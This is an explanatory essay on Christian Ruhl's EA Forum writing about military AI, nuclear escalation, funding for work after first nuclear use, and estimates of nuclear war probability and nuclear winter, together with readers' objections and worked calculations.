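# Christian Ruhl's EA Forum writing on nuclear war and military AI, and how readers answered it

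## Ruhl, the EA Forum and the 2022 posts on military AI

Christian Ruhl researches global catastrophic risks, which are events, such as a nuclear war, that could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. He took two master's degrees at Cambridge, writing one dissertation on Cold War nuclear strategy, and then managed a research programme on the future of the global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's think tank for global affairs. In November 2021 he joined Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies. Its researchers advise members on where the money would do most good, and it also runs its own funds. Ruhl is now its Global Catastrophic Risks Lead and manages its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

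Since 2022 Ruhl has posted much of this work on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a public website for people who want to use evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. Members comment on one another's posts, sometimes at length, and authors often reply. Readers also vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays a post. Ruhl has collected more than 1,100 karma points across his contributions, and his long 2023 posts on nuclear war and crisis hotlines had 83 each. Karma reflects only what voters liked, so one has to read the comments to find out whether an argument held up.

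Forum readers commonly judge a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the scale of the harm, neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is how much progress extra money or effort would bring. The factors multiply, so an enormous problem still scores badly if nobody can do anything about it or if others are already doing what can be done.

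### The May 2022 report

That test explains much about the report Ruhl posted in May 2022, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. Ruhl thought donors should focus on something other than the public's picture of the subject, the "killer robot" or "slaughterbot", a cheap drone that hunts people by itself. In the summary, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, he describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that matters chiefly because it makes larger disasters more likely, above all war between great powers and nuclear war. His subject also includes software that doesn't fire weapons, such as early-warning systems and programs that advise commanders.

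Speed is the simplest of the pathways he describes. A machine can detect, decide and fire faster than a person, so a commander who insists on human decisions may lose to one who does not. Once both sides have handed decisions to machines, a skirmish or an error can escalate before anyone understands it. Writers on the subject call the extreme case a flash war, after the flash crashes in which trading programs trigger one another.

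Ruhl doubts the seemingly obvious remedy of keeping a person in charge of the final decision, and one reason is automation bias. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have grounds to question it. An officer with a few minutes to decide and a screen full of incoming missiles may formally make the decision but in practice just approve the software's. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes a related argument, that the main danger comes from how AI rearranges people's work and judgement, and much less from the machine's autonomy.

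Accidents are another risk. As a military connects more systems, they can interact in more ways that no designer tested, and it becomes harder to tell a fault from an attack. A malfunction that would be harmless in peacetime can look like the opening of a war to a nervous rival. Military competition makes these risks worse, because a government that believes it is behind has a reason to field systems before testing them properly. Ruhl extends the worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. States that learn to trade safety for speed in weapons may do the same with AGI. The most extreme danger is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

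No war has yet started in any of these ways, so the case rests on plausible mechanisms. Ruhl ranks these risks above humanitarian concerns, such as unlawful killing by drones, partly because a nuclear war could kill billions and partly because fewer people work on them. The largest organisations in the field deal mostly with humanitarian questions. Few people study strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, and funding for that work is even scarcer. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had already argued on the Forum, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), that such weapons make wars, including nuclear war, more likely to start and to escalate.

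Ruhl disagreed with the campaigners about the remedy. He advised donors not to concentrate on a legally binding ban, the solution with the most advocates, because he judged it less tractable than the alternatives. He preferred confidence-building measures and research on the strategic risks. Confidence-building measures are limited steps that rivals take to reduce the chance of misreading each other, such as announcing tests in advance or agreeing on how their forces behave when they meet. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a Cold War example. He wanted this work to begin with the states most likely to build and use the systems, perhaps with only two of them taking part.

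Ruhl's pessimism about a treaty has held up. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes limited progress after more than a decade of talks, with states still divided even on definitions. Most states have called for regulation, according to Creutz's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General had urged them to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. But in its 2025 National Security Strategy, the US government promises American dominance in these weapons, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts. That is also a problem for Ruhl's own proposal, since a government intent on dominance may not want bilateral restraint either. But his proposal would require much less of that government than a ban would, and I think that is the main argument for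 it.

### What readers objected to

Matthijs Maas commented that he, Di Cooke and Kayla Matteucci had reached similar conclusions, but with more attention to the practical limits on building and using drone swarms. Their chapter, *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, went up on the Forum the following month. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions, within minutes to several years. They doubt that drone swarms will reach that level soon, because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with the means of mass killing that states already own. They see far more potential for catastrophe at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, and describe six ways AI could make escalation more likely. This supports Ruhl's ranking, because if swarms cannot kill on that scale directly, most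 of the remaining risk is indirect, through great-power and nuclear war.

Another reader pointed out that autonomous weapons already exist. The Forum's entry, *Autonomous weapon*, defines one as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A warship's close-in weapon system (CIWS), an automatic gun that shoots at fast-approaching objects, fits that definition, and a land mine arguably does too. The reader asked at what point a mine would become autonomous if engineers kept adding cleverer triggers, and what ethical rules should apply to a gun that has to fire before anyone can check the target.

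Ruhl agreed that the line is blurry and said that arguing over it had bogged down the UN debates for years. He would call many present systems "automated" rather than autonomous, but he put little weight on the distinction. He was concerned about increasing autonomy in a growing number of systems and its effect on international stability. He left the ethical question to specialists in humanitarian law.

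The reader was right that dozens of countries have used fully autonomous CIWS for years, as Maas and colleagues note. This does little to weaken Ruhl's argument, because a ban needs a precise definition of autonomous weapons, but the risk he describes grows as autonomy spreads, wherever the line is drawn. Confidence-building measures also need some definition of what they cover, but two governments can agree on a list of systems more easily than a UN conference can agree on a principle. Ruhl's reply did not explain, though, why newer systems should be more dangerous when navies have used these guns for decades without stumbling into a great war. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) suggests that the difference is the technology now replacing the fixed rules of older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which let engineers trace why a given input produced a given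 output.

The most damaging comment distinguished the speed of decisions from the speed of weapons. In cyberattacks or fights at short range, decisions are the bottleneck, and a flash war is conceivable. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, however fast the defender's computers are. A country whose forces can survive the strike gains little by responding sooner and risks responding to a false alarm.

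This reader argued that the famous near misses support some automation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. The reader argued that more and better sensors would have prevented the alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine debated using a nuclear weapon while American ships dropped signalling charges around them. In the reader's view, the officers would have had no reason to debate this if they had known what the charges were.

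Ruhl accepted the distinction and agreed that AI could allow more time for decisions if states make good choices about how to adopt it. This was partly why he thought a ban was the wrong framing. He also described an indirect risk that he said he should have spelled out in the report. A very fast cyber conflict might spill into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the other side might mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike.

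The concession narrows the report's claim about speed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise holds that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If both sides can retaliate, faster computers give neither a good reason to launch faster. Ruhl's indirect route remains possible, but it requires a cyber conflict, a spillover into nuclear systems and then a misreading. He gave no probability for any of these steps.

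### The warning about "arms races"

In July 2022 Ruhl published an article that seems to approach military competition from the opposite side. It began as a disagreement with *Are you really in a race?* (2022), in which Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, told Forum readers how American experts twice raced to build a terrible weapon against a rival who was not racing. Ruhl replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had left out the possibility that the experts' fears could have been correct. He thought the decision to start the Manhattan Project was right, because a murderous regime might have been on its way to the bomb. Belfield answered that the early decisions were defensible, but that better information would have been valuable and that the build-up continued even after the truth came out.

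The two then wrote an article together, as Ruhl explained in his Forum post, *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022). Their article, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), keeps Belfield's two cases. In the late 1950s American experts feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet intercontinental missiles against about forty American ones. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme for a bomb, but the Manhattan Project went on to absorb 0.4 percent of US output in 1944. Ruhl's criticism influenced the article, in which the two concede that the scientists "were surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given what they knew.

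Belfield and Ruhl thought such mistakes especially likely with AI, because software is hard for outsiders to verify and a government can fake progress in it. They cited the researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that rivals might spend heavily to copy abilities that nobody has. They also dismissed talk of an "AI gap" in China's favour, pointing to the lead the United States and its allies held in semiconductors, research and talent in 2022.

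Ruhl and Belfield's disagreement can be expressed as an inequality, though neither man wrote it this way. A sprint makes sense if *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the rival really is racing, *L* is the loss from letting it win, and *C* is the harm done by sprinting, including the earlier arrival of a dangerous weapon. Ruhl stressed in his comment how large *L* was in 1942, while Belfield stressed in his reply that good intelligence could have corrected the estimate of *p*. If *C* is a tenth of *L*, sprinting breaks even at a ten percent chance of a real race. If the technology also endangers the sprinter, so that *C* is half of *L*, the chance has to exceed 50 percent for a sprint to make sense.

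On this reading, the article and the May report are consistent. A race that begins in error still produces real weapons and real pressure to skip tests, and Ruhl had said in his comment that the report also covered misperceived capabilities. Confidence-building measures help in either case, because they can expose an imaginary race or moderate a real one. The historical support is weaker than it looks, however. A commenter on Belfield's post complained that he had based his lessons on two mistaken races and mentioned only briefly the cases where a rival was underestimated, such as the American belief that the Soviets, who tested a bomb in 1949, would need a decade to build one. Belfield conceded that he had shown a danger and not a general pattern, and the joint article does not establish a general pattern either.

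### The return to the subject in 2026

Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, wrote the organisation's 2026 retrospective, *What happens when war gets automated?* He says the horizon "has moved closer", and points to the US military's new Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in April. One forecast cited in the 2022 report failed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given odds on an autonomous assassination by 2025, and the question resolved "no". Lerner says it was close, citing early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires.

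The report had also cited an estimate by Aguirre that AI could push the cost of killing a person in war below $400. Lerner writes that Ukraine's drones are "almost there" at around $1,000, which is two and a half times as much, and his figure is for drones in general, not only those that choose their own targets. At $1,000 each, the million deaths in Maas's threshold would cost $1 billion, which many governments could afford. The price of drones is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt that swarms are a catastrophic risk. The case against that risk now depends on whether anyone could produce, transport and launch so many drones against a defended country, and the price paid at the Ukrainian front is little evidence about that.

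Lerner reports that AI allowed the Israeli military in Gaza to identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. He adds that the report's prediction of catastrophically fast battlefield decisions may already have come true in US actions in Iran. Both examples show faster killing in wars that had already begun, not the unintended escalation between nuclear powers that made speed a global concern in 2022. The best news for Ruhl's approach is that Presidents Biden and Xi publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, after US–China talks on AI that Founders Pledge had helped to fund.

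Lerner cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be unprecedented, but 50 deaths is far below Maas's threshold of one million, and Ruhl had urged donors to look beyond slaughterbots.

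## Preparing for the time after first nuclear use: the February 2023 post and its critics

In February 2023 Ruhl turned from how a nuclear war might start to what donors could do about one that had already started. His post, *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, came out of a Founders Pledge project on who funds work on nuclear risk. He claimed that donors had almost entirely neglected work that would matter after the first weapon went off.

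### How neglect became the guide

Ruhl was looking for "the nuclear equivalent of mosquito nets", a phrase he took from the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis. In global health, a donor can do a lot of good by following the simple rule of helping the world's poorest people, because the same sum does far more for them than for anyone in a rich country. Ruhl uses the term "impact multiplier" for a fact like this, which makes one class of grants more effective than another. With enough multipliers, a donor can rank grants without knowing how many lives any of them would save.

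The size of a war supplies an easy one. Suppose that a nuclear terrorist would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war between the United States and Russia a billion. All else equal, it is then 10,000 times more effective to work on preventing the war. (All else is obviously not equal, as Ruhl says in a footnote.)

Donors can use this to decide which wars to worry about, but not what to do about them. They could fund unofficial talks on arms control, research on AI and strategic stability, food reserves or campaigns for disarmament, and Ruhl thinks nobody can say which would work best. Experts disagree even on whether a state should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Ruhl quotes what the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven reportedly told an officer who called him inexperienced: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Historians cannot rerun a crisis, forecasters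 have too few nuclear wars to check their forecasts against, and players in a war game may not behave as leaders would.

Ruhl reasons that if nobody can tell which projects work best, money should go where little has gone before. He combines this with robust diversification, an idea from his colleagues' guide to climate philanthropy, which means spreading grants over strategies that fail in different circumstances and giving extra weight to those that still work in the worst cases. Most nuclear grants aim to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon. Those grants would all fail at once if a weapon were used, so a diversified donor would also fund work that is useful afterwards.

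Ruhl therefore divides the field at the first nuclear explosion, the "boom". Work left of boom acts before it, and includes disarmament, non-proliferation and ending conventional wars before they turn nuclear. Work right of boom acts after it, and includes food reserves, shelters, missile defence and research on nuclear winter, as well as escalation control, which here means keeping a limited nuclear war from growing into an all-out one. Some work belongs on both sides, such as deterrence, which may prevent a second strike as well as a first.

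Ruhl writes that almost all of the harm from a nuclear war would come well after first use ("right of boom"). That is true, but it doesn't by itself favour work on that period, because preventing first use would prevent the later harm too. Let *p* be the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon, *q* the chance that the war then becomes all-out, and *D* the damage an all-out war would do. The expected damage from all-out war is *p* × *q* × *D*, so a grant that lowers any one of the three by a tenth lowers the expected damage by a tenth. Lowering *p* also prevents smaller wars. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, an essay that grew out of a 2022 research programme in Cambridge, had already argued for prioritising the prevention of any nuclear war over preventing or preparing for the worst ones. A donor who prefers to fund work on the period after first use has to believe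 that *q* or *D* is cheaper to lower than *p*. Ruhl's evidence for this is how little anyone has spent on trying to lower *q* or *D*.

### One dollar in thirty

Ruhl searched the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation giving, for nuclear grants that might support work on what happens after first nuclear use ("right of boom"). He included doubtful cases and added grants he found elsewhere. The total was about $16.7 million out of roughly $530 million between 2012 and 2022, or at most about 3%. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that even this estimate seemed too high.

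About $12.5 million of the money went to research on nuclear winter and ways of feeding people after a catastrophe. Only one of the grants that Ruhl marked as definitely right of boom was expressly for controlling escalation. It gave George Washington University $400,000 in 2017, less than a thousandth of all nuclear philanthropy over the period. Some of the grants he was less sure about also touch on escalation, but the work he was keenest on clearly received much less than one dollar in thirty.

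The estimate covers only private money. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, also plans how a nuclear war would be fought, and governments pay for missile defence, which Ruhl lists on the right of boom. Ruhl could not measure this spending and suspects that secrecy makes it impossible to do so. He and Acton see the government's interest as a reason for outsiders to join in, since officials who already think about a problem are easier to influence. Acton adds that military planners tend to ask how to win the war, which leaves other questions open. Both points are reasonable, but they concern influence. The search shows that foundations neglect the right of boom, but not how far governments do.

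### Good and bad reasons for the neglect

Ruhl accepts that donors may have good reasons to stay away, and he goes through eight possible explanations:

- Donors have other moral priorities. Some think nuclear weapons are wrong even if nobody uses them, or value disarmament for its own sake.
- The work is politically distasteful. Acton says the left fears that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help the case for new low-yield weapons, while the right fears looking like Dr Strangelove.
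- It looks bad, especially to a foundation's board.
- It is too technical for some donors.
- Donors think it cannot succeed.
- Donors think it is dangerous.
- Researchers don't propose it, because they dislike the subject or assume that nobody will pay.
- Foundations take their lead from government, where most of the relevant offices work on prevention.

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible would be justified in neglecting this work only if it were futile or dangerous. A donor with other moral priorities may be right to spend the money elsewhere, but is pursuing a different goal. A shortage of willing researchers would limit how quickly anyone could spend new money, though the money might also attract more researchers. The remaining explanations describe how a good opportunity could go unused for decades, and Ruhl's argument depends on that having happened.

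One objection is that such preparation is dangerous because studying limited nuclear war makes it seem winnable, and shelters and food reserves make it seem survivable, so leaders become more willing to risk it. Ruhl calls the concern valid but answers that accidents and unintended escalation happen anyway, and the world should insure against them. He adds that civil defence might make an attacker less sure of what its weapons would achieve, and so less likely to use them.

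The insurance argument does not answer the objection, because insurance can do more harm than good if it makes the accident more likely. If preparations cut the damage of a war by 20 percent, a 25 percent rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), while a smaller rise would still leave the world better off. Ruhl did not quantify either effect and suggested that more research could help settle the question.

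Vasco Grilo, a Forum reader, disputed the other answer in a comment on Ruhl's longer report from that July, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023). Grilo wrote that uncertainty generally makes war more likely and is one of five causes of war that the economist Chris Blattman lists. Ruhl did not reply. He could have said that Blattman's example involves a different kind of uncertainty. Two states that underestimate each other's resolve may go to war by mistake, whereas a state that doubts its strike would work has a reason to hold back. But civil defence could produce both kinds of uncertainty if a government with good shelters becomes more willing to stand firm and its rival fails to notice.

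### Can donors affect escalation?

Stephen Clare, a former Founders Pledge researcher, was most worried by the futility explanation. Ruhl had described the pessimistic donor as someone who thinks a nuclear war is almost certain to become all-out. He replied that nobody knows whether it would, and that limiting a war might even be easier than preventing one. Clare pointed out that a pessimistic donor need only believe that philanthropists cannot change how far a war escalates, whatever the odds of all-out war. He found this plausible because leaders struggle to control a war once it has begun, and because fewer people then make the decisions, under more political pressure and with more at stake.

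Ruhl conceded that he had phrased the point wrongly and that the tractability of escalation control "is probably the biggest issue here". He still expected some easy gains because few people had looked for them, and he named three projects. The first was to study how to keep a nuclear war with North Korea limited, and to help the United States and China agree on guardrails in advance. The second was to examine how governments can tell each other during a nuclear war that they want to stop, and on what terms. He was especially interested in China's attitude to such communication. The third was to find out whether any of the Cold War's two-player theory applies to escalation among the United States, Russia and a China with a much larger arsenal.

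All of this work would take place before a war, when officials still have time to listen. That partly answers Clare's point that there would be little chance to influence them after the first explosion. But leaders still might not follow the plans during a war. Ruhl's post cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel on Chinese experts, who believe that nobody could control escalation after even a limited nuclear strike. If Chinese leaders share that belief, American plans for a limited war may fail because China would not cooperate in limiting it. The same belief would also be a good reason to talk to them beforehand.

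A neglected field does not necessarily offer easy gains. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget produces the same amount of progress in that field. An extra dollar then reduces risk thirty times as much in a field with a thirtieth of the money, but only if a doubling achieves as much there as in the larger field. If a doubling there reduces risk only a thirtieth as much, an extra dollar achieves the same in both fields.

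Easy gains would be likely if people had avoided the subject for reasons unrelated to its promise, and Acton's account of the politics is some evidence that they did. But strategists have studied limited war between Washington and Moscow since the early Cold War, and may already have found most of the easy gains. There is much less work on China or on three-way escalation, so Ruhl's optimism is more convincing there.

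David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, a charity on Ruhl's list of recipients that researches how to feed people after a catastrophe. He wanted numbers, and preferred to divide the field into prevention, response and resilience. He argued that much research on the effects of nuclear war is meant to help prevent one, so response and resilience might each get a hundredth as much money as prevention. The grants partly support his argument. Research on nuclear winter at Rutgers University received about $8 million, nearly half of Ruhl's total, and counting it as prevention would lower the right-of-boom share from one dollar in thirty to about one in sixty.

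Denkenberger added that neglect does not prove that such work is highly cost-effective, and recommended models that estimate cost-effectiveness directly. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* describes one such model for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and bacteria that live on natural gas. The model repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, which produces a range of estimates. The range is only as good as the guesses behind it, but the modeller has to include a guess for tractability, which a donor using a neglect ratio can leave out.

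Ruhl replied that the models were very helpful and that he planned to cite them. He kept his own division because stopping a war after limited first use is also a form of prevention, since it prevents the largest wars. The July report added to his argument from neglect with an appendix of cost-effectiveness and break-even analyses.

### Counting the money that would come later

Grilo had a more basic objection to the one-in-thirty figure, which he first raised in February. People usually judge neglect by past spending, but he asked whether they should also count expected future spending. Once a nuclear war has begun, nobody will spend money to prevent it, but governments would spend enormous sums to cope with it. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year and the world would spend $1 trillion in response, the expected spending to the right of boom is $1 billion a year.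 Grilo noted that this was about twice what donors had spent to the left of boom from 2012 to 2022. He understated his case by comparing one year with a decade, since the ratio of annual spending is about twenty to one.

Ruhl forgot to answer, as he later admitted, and Grilo repeated the question under the July report. This time Ruhl gave six reasons why money does more before a war:

- Many nuclear wars would escalate faster than donors and officials can act, so tools such as better hotlines have to exist already.
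- Donors' investments might collapse, perhaps along with the financial system they need to move money.
- Governments and small donors would flood the field with aid, so a private donor would add little. Ruhl compared pandemic preparation before 2020 with COVID relief after it.
- Less than $10 million can now shape the direction of the whole field, and after a catastrophe nobody might notice it.
- Some technologies, such as new ways of producing food, take years to develop.
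- Governments take a long time to adopt new policies.

The collapse of donors' wealth would reduce the money available, but the flood of aid would increase it, and Grilo was assuming something close to that flood. The points about time are stronger, because even a trillion dollars may not make up for a late start.

Grilo agreed that spending in advance is most likely more effective, and suggested it might be 30 times as effective. Dividing $1 billion by 30 gives about $33 million a year, close to the $30 million he thought donors were spending on prevention. He concluded that even after this generous discount, it was not obvious that preparing for the time after first nuclear use was far more neglected than prevention.

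Johannes Ackva, a colleague of Ruhl's who manages the Founders Pledge climate fund and was an author of its climate guide, thought a discount of 30 was "vastly too low". He argued that early investments attract later ones, that money cannot speed up every physical process, and that some opportunities vanish when war begins. For example, nobody can set up a telephone line between Washington and Moscow while the two are fighting a nuclear war. He guessed that the right discount was probably in the thousands, and perhaps infinite for some kinds of work, but said he had no time to estimate it.

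The size of the discount determines the conclusion. The table uses Grilo's method and adds the $1 million a year (a thirtieth of $30 million) that donors would already be spending on the right of boom.

| Discount | Expected post-war spending, after the discount | With current right-of-boom grants | Prevention funding as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $33 million a year | $34 million a year | 0.9 |
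| 1,000 | $1 million a year | $2 million a year | 15 |
| 5,000 | $0.2 million a year | $1.2 million a year | 25 |

At 30 the neglect disappears, at 1,000 half of it remains, and at 5,000 Ruhl's ratio is nearly intact. The other inputs matter just as much, since a tenfold higher chance of war has the same effect as a tenfold smaller discount. The comparison is also lopsided, because Grilo's trillion dollars would come mostly from governments, while his $30 million leaves out government spending on prevention. Counting that spending would make the left of boom look much less neglected.

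Ackva also objected that a discount of 30 would imply that society should hardly prepare for rare catastrophes at all. Preparation is wasted if no war comes. If the chance of war is 0.1 percent a year, a preparation that lasts one year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useful, so it has to be more than 1,000 times as effective per dollar as spending after a war to be the better choice. One that lasts twenty years has about a 2 percent chance of being useful and has to be more than 50 times as effective.

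Grilo's division by 30 makes sense only if he had already allowed for this. He did not say whether he had, and Ackva assumed that he hadn't. If Ackva's own "thousands" also leave it out, they shrink too. A discount of 5,000 would fall to 100 for a preparation that lasts twenty years, which would raise the value of the expected post-war spending from $0.2 million to $10 million a year. Prevention would then have just under three times as much money as the right of boom, rather than thirty times as much.

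Grilo did not defend the number 30 further. He answered that nuclear risk as a whole could be badly neglected even if its two sides were equally neglected, and Ackva agreed.

Applying a single discount to everything right of boom is probably a mistake. Ackva's telephone line has to exist before the war, so later spending can't replace it, and the same is true of most escalation control. Feeding the survivors would take years, so money that arrived late could still do a great deal of good if someone had done the research in time. Grilo's objection is therefore strongest against relief and recovery, while Clare's doubt about tractability is strongest against escalation control.

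## How likely and how deadly: the July 2023 nuclear guide and its critics

Grilo's calculations about post-war spending depended on a probability of nuclear war, and any case for preparing for one also depends on an estimate of the damage. In his July 2023 guide, Ruhl collects the available estimates of both and tells donors not to trust them much.

### About one percent a year

Luisa Rodriguez, a global priorities researcher, averaged several published estimates and put the annual chance of nuclear war at 1.1 percent, and of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent. For Founders Pledge, Ruhl added more estimates to her list, averaged them differently and got 0.986 percent for any nuclear war. He also cites Martin Hellman, who reasoned from past crises and civilisation's survival so far to estimate around 1 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 10 percent.

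Rodriguez used the arithmetic mean, adding up the probabilities and dividing by how many there were. Ruhl used the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Hellman's extremes of 0.1 and 10 percent have an arithmetic mean of about 5 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 1 percent. One high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean but has much less effect on the geometric mean of odds. Ruhl changed both the list of estimates and the method, so the small gap between his result and Rodriguez's doesn't show that the choice of method makes little difference.

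At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99^50), assuming the annual risk never changes and each year is independent. Hellman's lower bound gives a 5 percent chance over the same period, and his upper bound gives more than 99 percent.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 narrows this range somewhat. If the risk had been 10 percent every year, the world would have had about a 1 in 3,700 chance of reaching 2023 without another nuclear war. At 1 percent a year the chance would have been 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would have been 92 percent. That is strong evidence against the top of Hellman's range, but it favours the bottom over the middle by only two to one.

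Ruhl warns against inferring even this much. If nuclear wars tend to kill the people who would have counted them, survivors will underestimate how often they happen. He doesn't think this is a strong objection, since most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to do the counting. He also points out that governments design nuclear policies partly to influence how dangerous a war looks, which makes the real danger harder to judge. The estimates also lump a single explosion together with an all-out war and leave out the probability that one escalates into the other. This is the most awkward gap for Ruhl's own programme, because escalation control is supposed to change that probability.

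He had been more hopeful about forecasting a year earlier. In *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock* (2022), he noted that the clock's "seconds to midnight" do not translate into a probability, and proposed that governments use crowds of trained forecasters. They usually start from a base rate, such as how often countries invade one another, and adjust it as news comes in. Organisers can then check whether events the forecasters call 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. Nobody can run that check on nuclear war, so the article proposes reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters earlier feedback by rewarding them for predicting what another skilled panel will say. Founders Pledge members had helped to pay for this research. The method can expose careless forecasters, but two panels that share a mistake will still score well.

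Near misses are also hard to use as evidence of how likely nuclear war is. Ruhl recalls that in 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, blocked the use of a nuclear torpedo. But historians now think that another famous case, NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise, was much less dangerous than its reputation suggests. A long list of close calls could mean that the world is lucky, that the nuclear threshold is hard to cross, or that few of the calls were really close. Ruhl does not choose between these explanations, and keeps to his earlier point that accidents happen.

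The shortage of past nuclear wars also limits how well AI can predict the next one. Ruhl separates tactical warning (notice that an attack has begun) from strategic warning (notice that one may be coming). In the 1980s the Soviet RYaN programme tried to produce strategic warning by adding up supposed signs of an attack, such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. A government could now use machine learning for this, but there are no nuclear surprise attacks for the system to learn from, and Ruhl worries about false alarms. Suppose a real attack comes once a century, and the system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. It will produce three or four false alarms for every real attack. Ruhl allows that well-managed AI could also improve threat assessment.

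### Does the damage grow faster than the war?

Ruhl is more confident that the damage is superlinear, meaning that it grows more than in proportion to the size of the war. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people, so a hundred such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million if deaths grew in proportion. He compares this with a 2022 model of a hypothetical war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of roughly that size. Lili Xia and colleagues, who built the model, estimate that 27 million people would die directly and more than 250 million could starve. Ruhl writes that going from one bomb to two doubles the deaths, but going from one to a hundred multiplies them by about 1,000.

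Some of that increase is unrelated to the number of bombs. The 27 million direct deaths from a hundred weapons average 270,000 per weapon, about two to four times the toll at Hiroshima, probably because the cities in the model hold more people. The model's total is about 280 million deaths, roughly ten times as many as a hundred weapons would cause at that rate. All of the excess comes from nuclear winter, the cooling and crop loss caused by soot that burning cities send into the stratosphere.

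Ruhl has serious doubts about nuclear winter, and Founders Pledge calls the science "shoddy" in its summary of the guide. Estimates of the cooling after a 100-weapon war range from slight effects near the poles to a global average of nearly 2°C. Nobody knows how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which depends on the season, the clouds, the rain and the targets. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, climate scientists who led much of the research, agreed with Ruhl that strikes on missile silos in a desert would produce less smoke than strikes on cities. Many of the studies with high death tolls assume that farmers don't adapt. Some also ignore global warming, which might offset part of the cooling, although a sudden frost could still ruin a harvest. Ruhl answers that even if the estimates are too high by a factor of two, more than 100 million people could starve.

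A factor of two is a small allowance given how widely estimates of the soot vary. Grilo later adjusted results from two rival research groups to estimate how much soot each kiloton of explosive yield would put into the stratosphere, and the two estimates differed by a factor of almost 70. In *Nuclear winter scepticism*, which he posted a month after the guide, he passed on an argument that an influential 2008 study had overstated the soot by a factor of about 191. A commenter disputed several of the inputs. But if a correction of that size were right, even a war between the United States and Russia would put less than a million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and most of the superlinearity would disappear.

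Ruhl also concedes that the curve may flatten for very large wars. Soot particles might clump together and fall out sooner, and each extra tonne blocks less light once the sky is dark. Attackers would also run out of useful targets and, in Churchill's phrase, "make the rubble bounce". In that case the harm would follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. Ruhl thinks donors don't need to know where it levels off, only that big wars are disproportionately worse than very limited ones.

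Grilo questioned whether the curve is superlinear. Using Xia's table of scenarios, he plotted the number of people without food in the second year against the amount of soot and fitted a straight line through zero. He reported that the line accounts for 96.8 percent of the variation (its R²). The table below gives Xia's scenarios, with two ratios added.

| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food (millions) | Per million tonnes of soot (millions) | Per weapon (millions) |
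|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 255 | 51 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 926 | 58 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 1,426 | 53 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 2,081 | 56 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 2,512 | 53 | 5.0 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 5,341 | 36 | 1.2 |

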